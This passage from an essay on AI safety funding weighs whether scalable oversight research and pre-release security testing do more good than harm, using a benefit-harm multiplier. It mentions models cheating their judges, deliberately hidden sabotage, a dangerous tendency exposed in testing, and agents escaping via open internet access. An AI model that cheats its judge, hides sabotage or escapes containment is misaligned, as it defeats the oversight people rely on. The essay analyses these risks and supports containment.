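where p is the chance that the work helps, if it has any effect at all, and h is the size of the harm it does otherwise, relative to the benefit. A reply to the post quotes placeholder values from Rethink Priorities' model for a large project on AI risk. The project has a 97.3% chance of doing nothing. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it helps and a 30% chance that it does harm, with the harm 30% as large as the benefit. The multiplier is then 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.61. If the harm were as large as the benefit, it would be 0.4.

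When the multiplier is negative, the usual criteria of scale, neglectedness and solvability count against a project, because high scores on them mean it will do more harm. The reply also notes that nearly all of the model's estimates became negative under its weighting schemes for risk aversion. Since the inputs were placeholders, this is a good reason to estimate p and h carefully, but not evidence that safety research does harm.

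### Two programmes under the criterion

Defenders of research on scalable oversight, which includes debate, argue that once AI exceeds human abilities, people will by definition need such methods to tell, for example, whether a system is writing subtly malicious code. They can also cite Kenton and colleagues' debate training, which produced a large gain in safety for a small gain in capability, since it largely stopped a model from cheating its judge but barely raised the model's peak accuracy.

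Doubters reply that getting a superhuman system to do what people want is just a late stage of capability research, and that lie detectors and monitoring could serve much of the same purpose. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues list arguments like these on both sides but consider such intuitions a poor guide. They base their own objection on measured correlations with capability, which are 0.78 and 0.89 for two datasets common in oversight experiments. Even the result on cheating has commercial value, because a company can train a model for longer if the judge is harder to fool.

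Oversight research scores highly on scale, but it is less neglected than it looks if developers have their own reasons to fund it. Whether it does more good than harm depends largely on what the researchers measure. A project that tests whether supervisors catch deliberately hidden sabotage better justifies a high p than one that reports higher scores on science questions. A funder can ask for both measurements on the same model before renewing a grant.

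Security testing before release has a more direct downside. Defenders of this testing say that developers can't choose safeguards or decide who should have access without knowing what a model can do. AISI's tests exposed a dangerous tendency while a small team was watching for unusual activity, and the team stopped every run within about an hour of the alert. The remedies, blocking internet access and monitoring tests live, also cost little compared with training a model.

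Doubters can answer that these tests run the most capable models with some safeguards removed, when an escape would do the most damage. Any one laboratory can decide that open internet access is worth the risk, so the unilateralist's curse applies. Ren and colleagues observe that benchmarks act as implicit contests between developers, so published hacking scores may also encourage competition. And a test brings little benefit if the company would release the model whatever the result.

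Much of the harm in 2026 came from poor containment, which testers can improve while still learning most of what they learn now. Better containment lowers h and leaves the case for testing fairly strong, if the results can still change a decision about release. A funder could require someone other than the tester to confirm that an environment is sealed before each series of runs. It could also require testers to compensate any outsiders they harm, which would give them a reason to look for a forgotten internet connection before an agent finds it.
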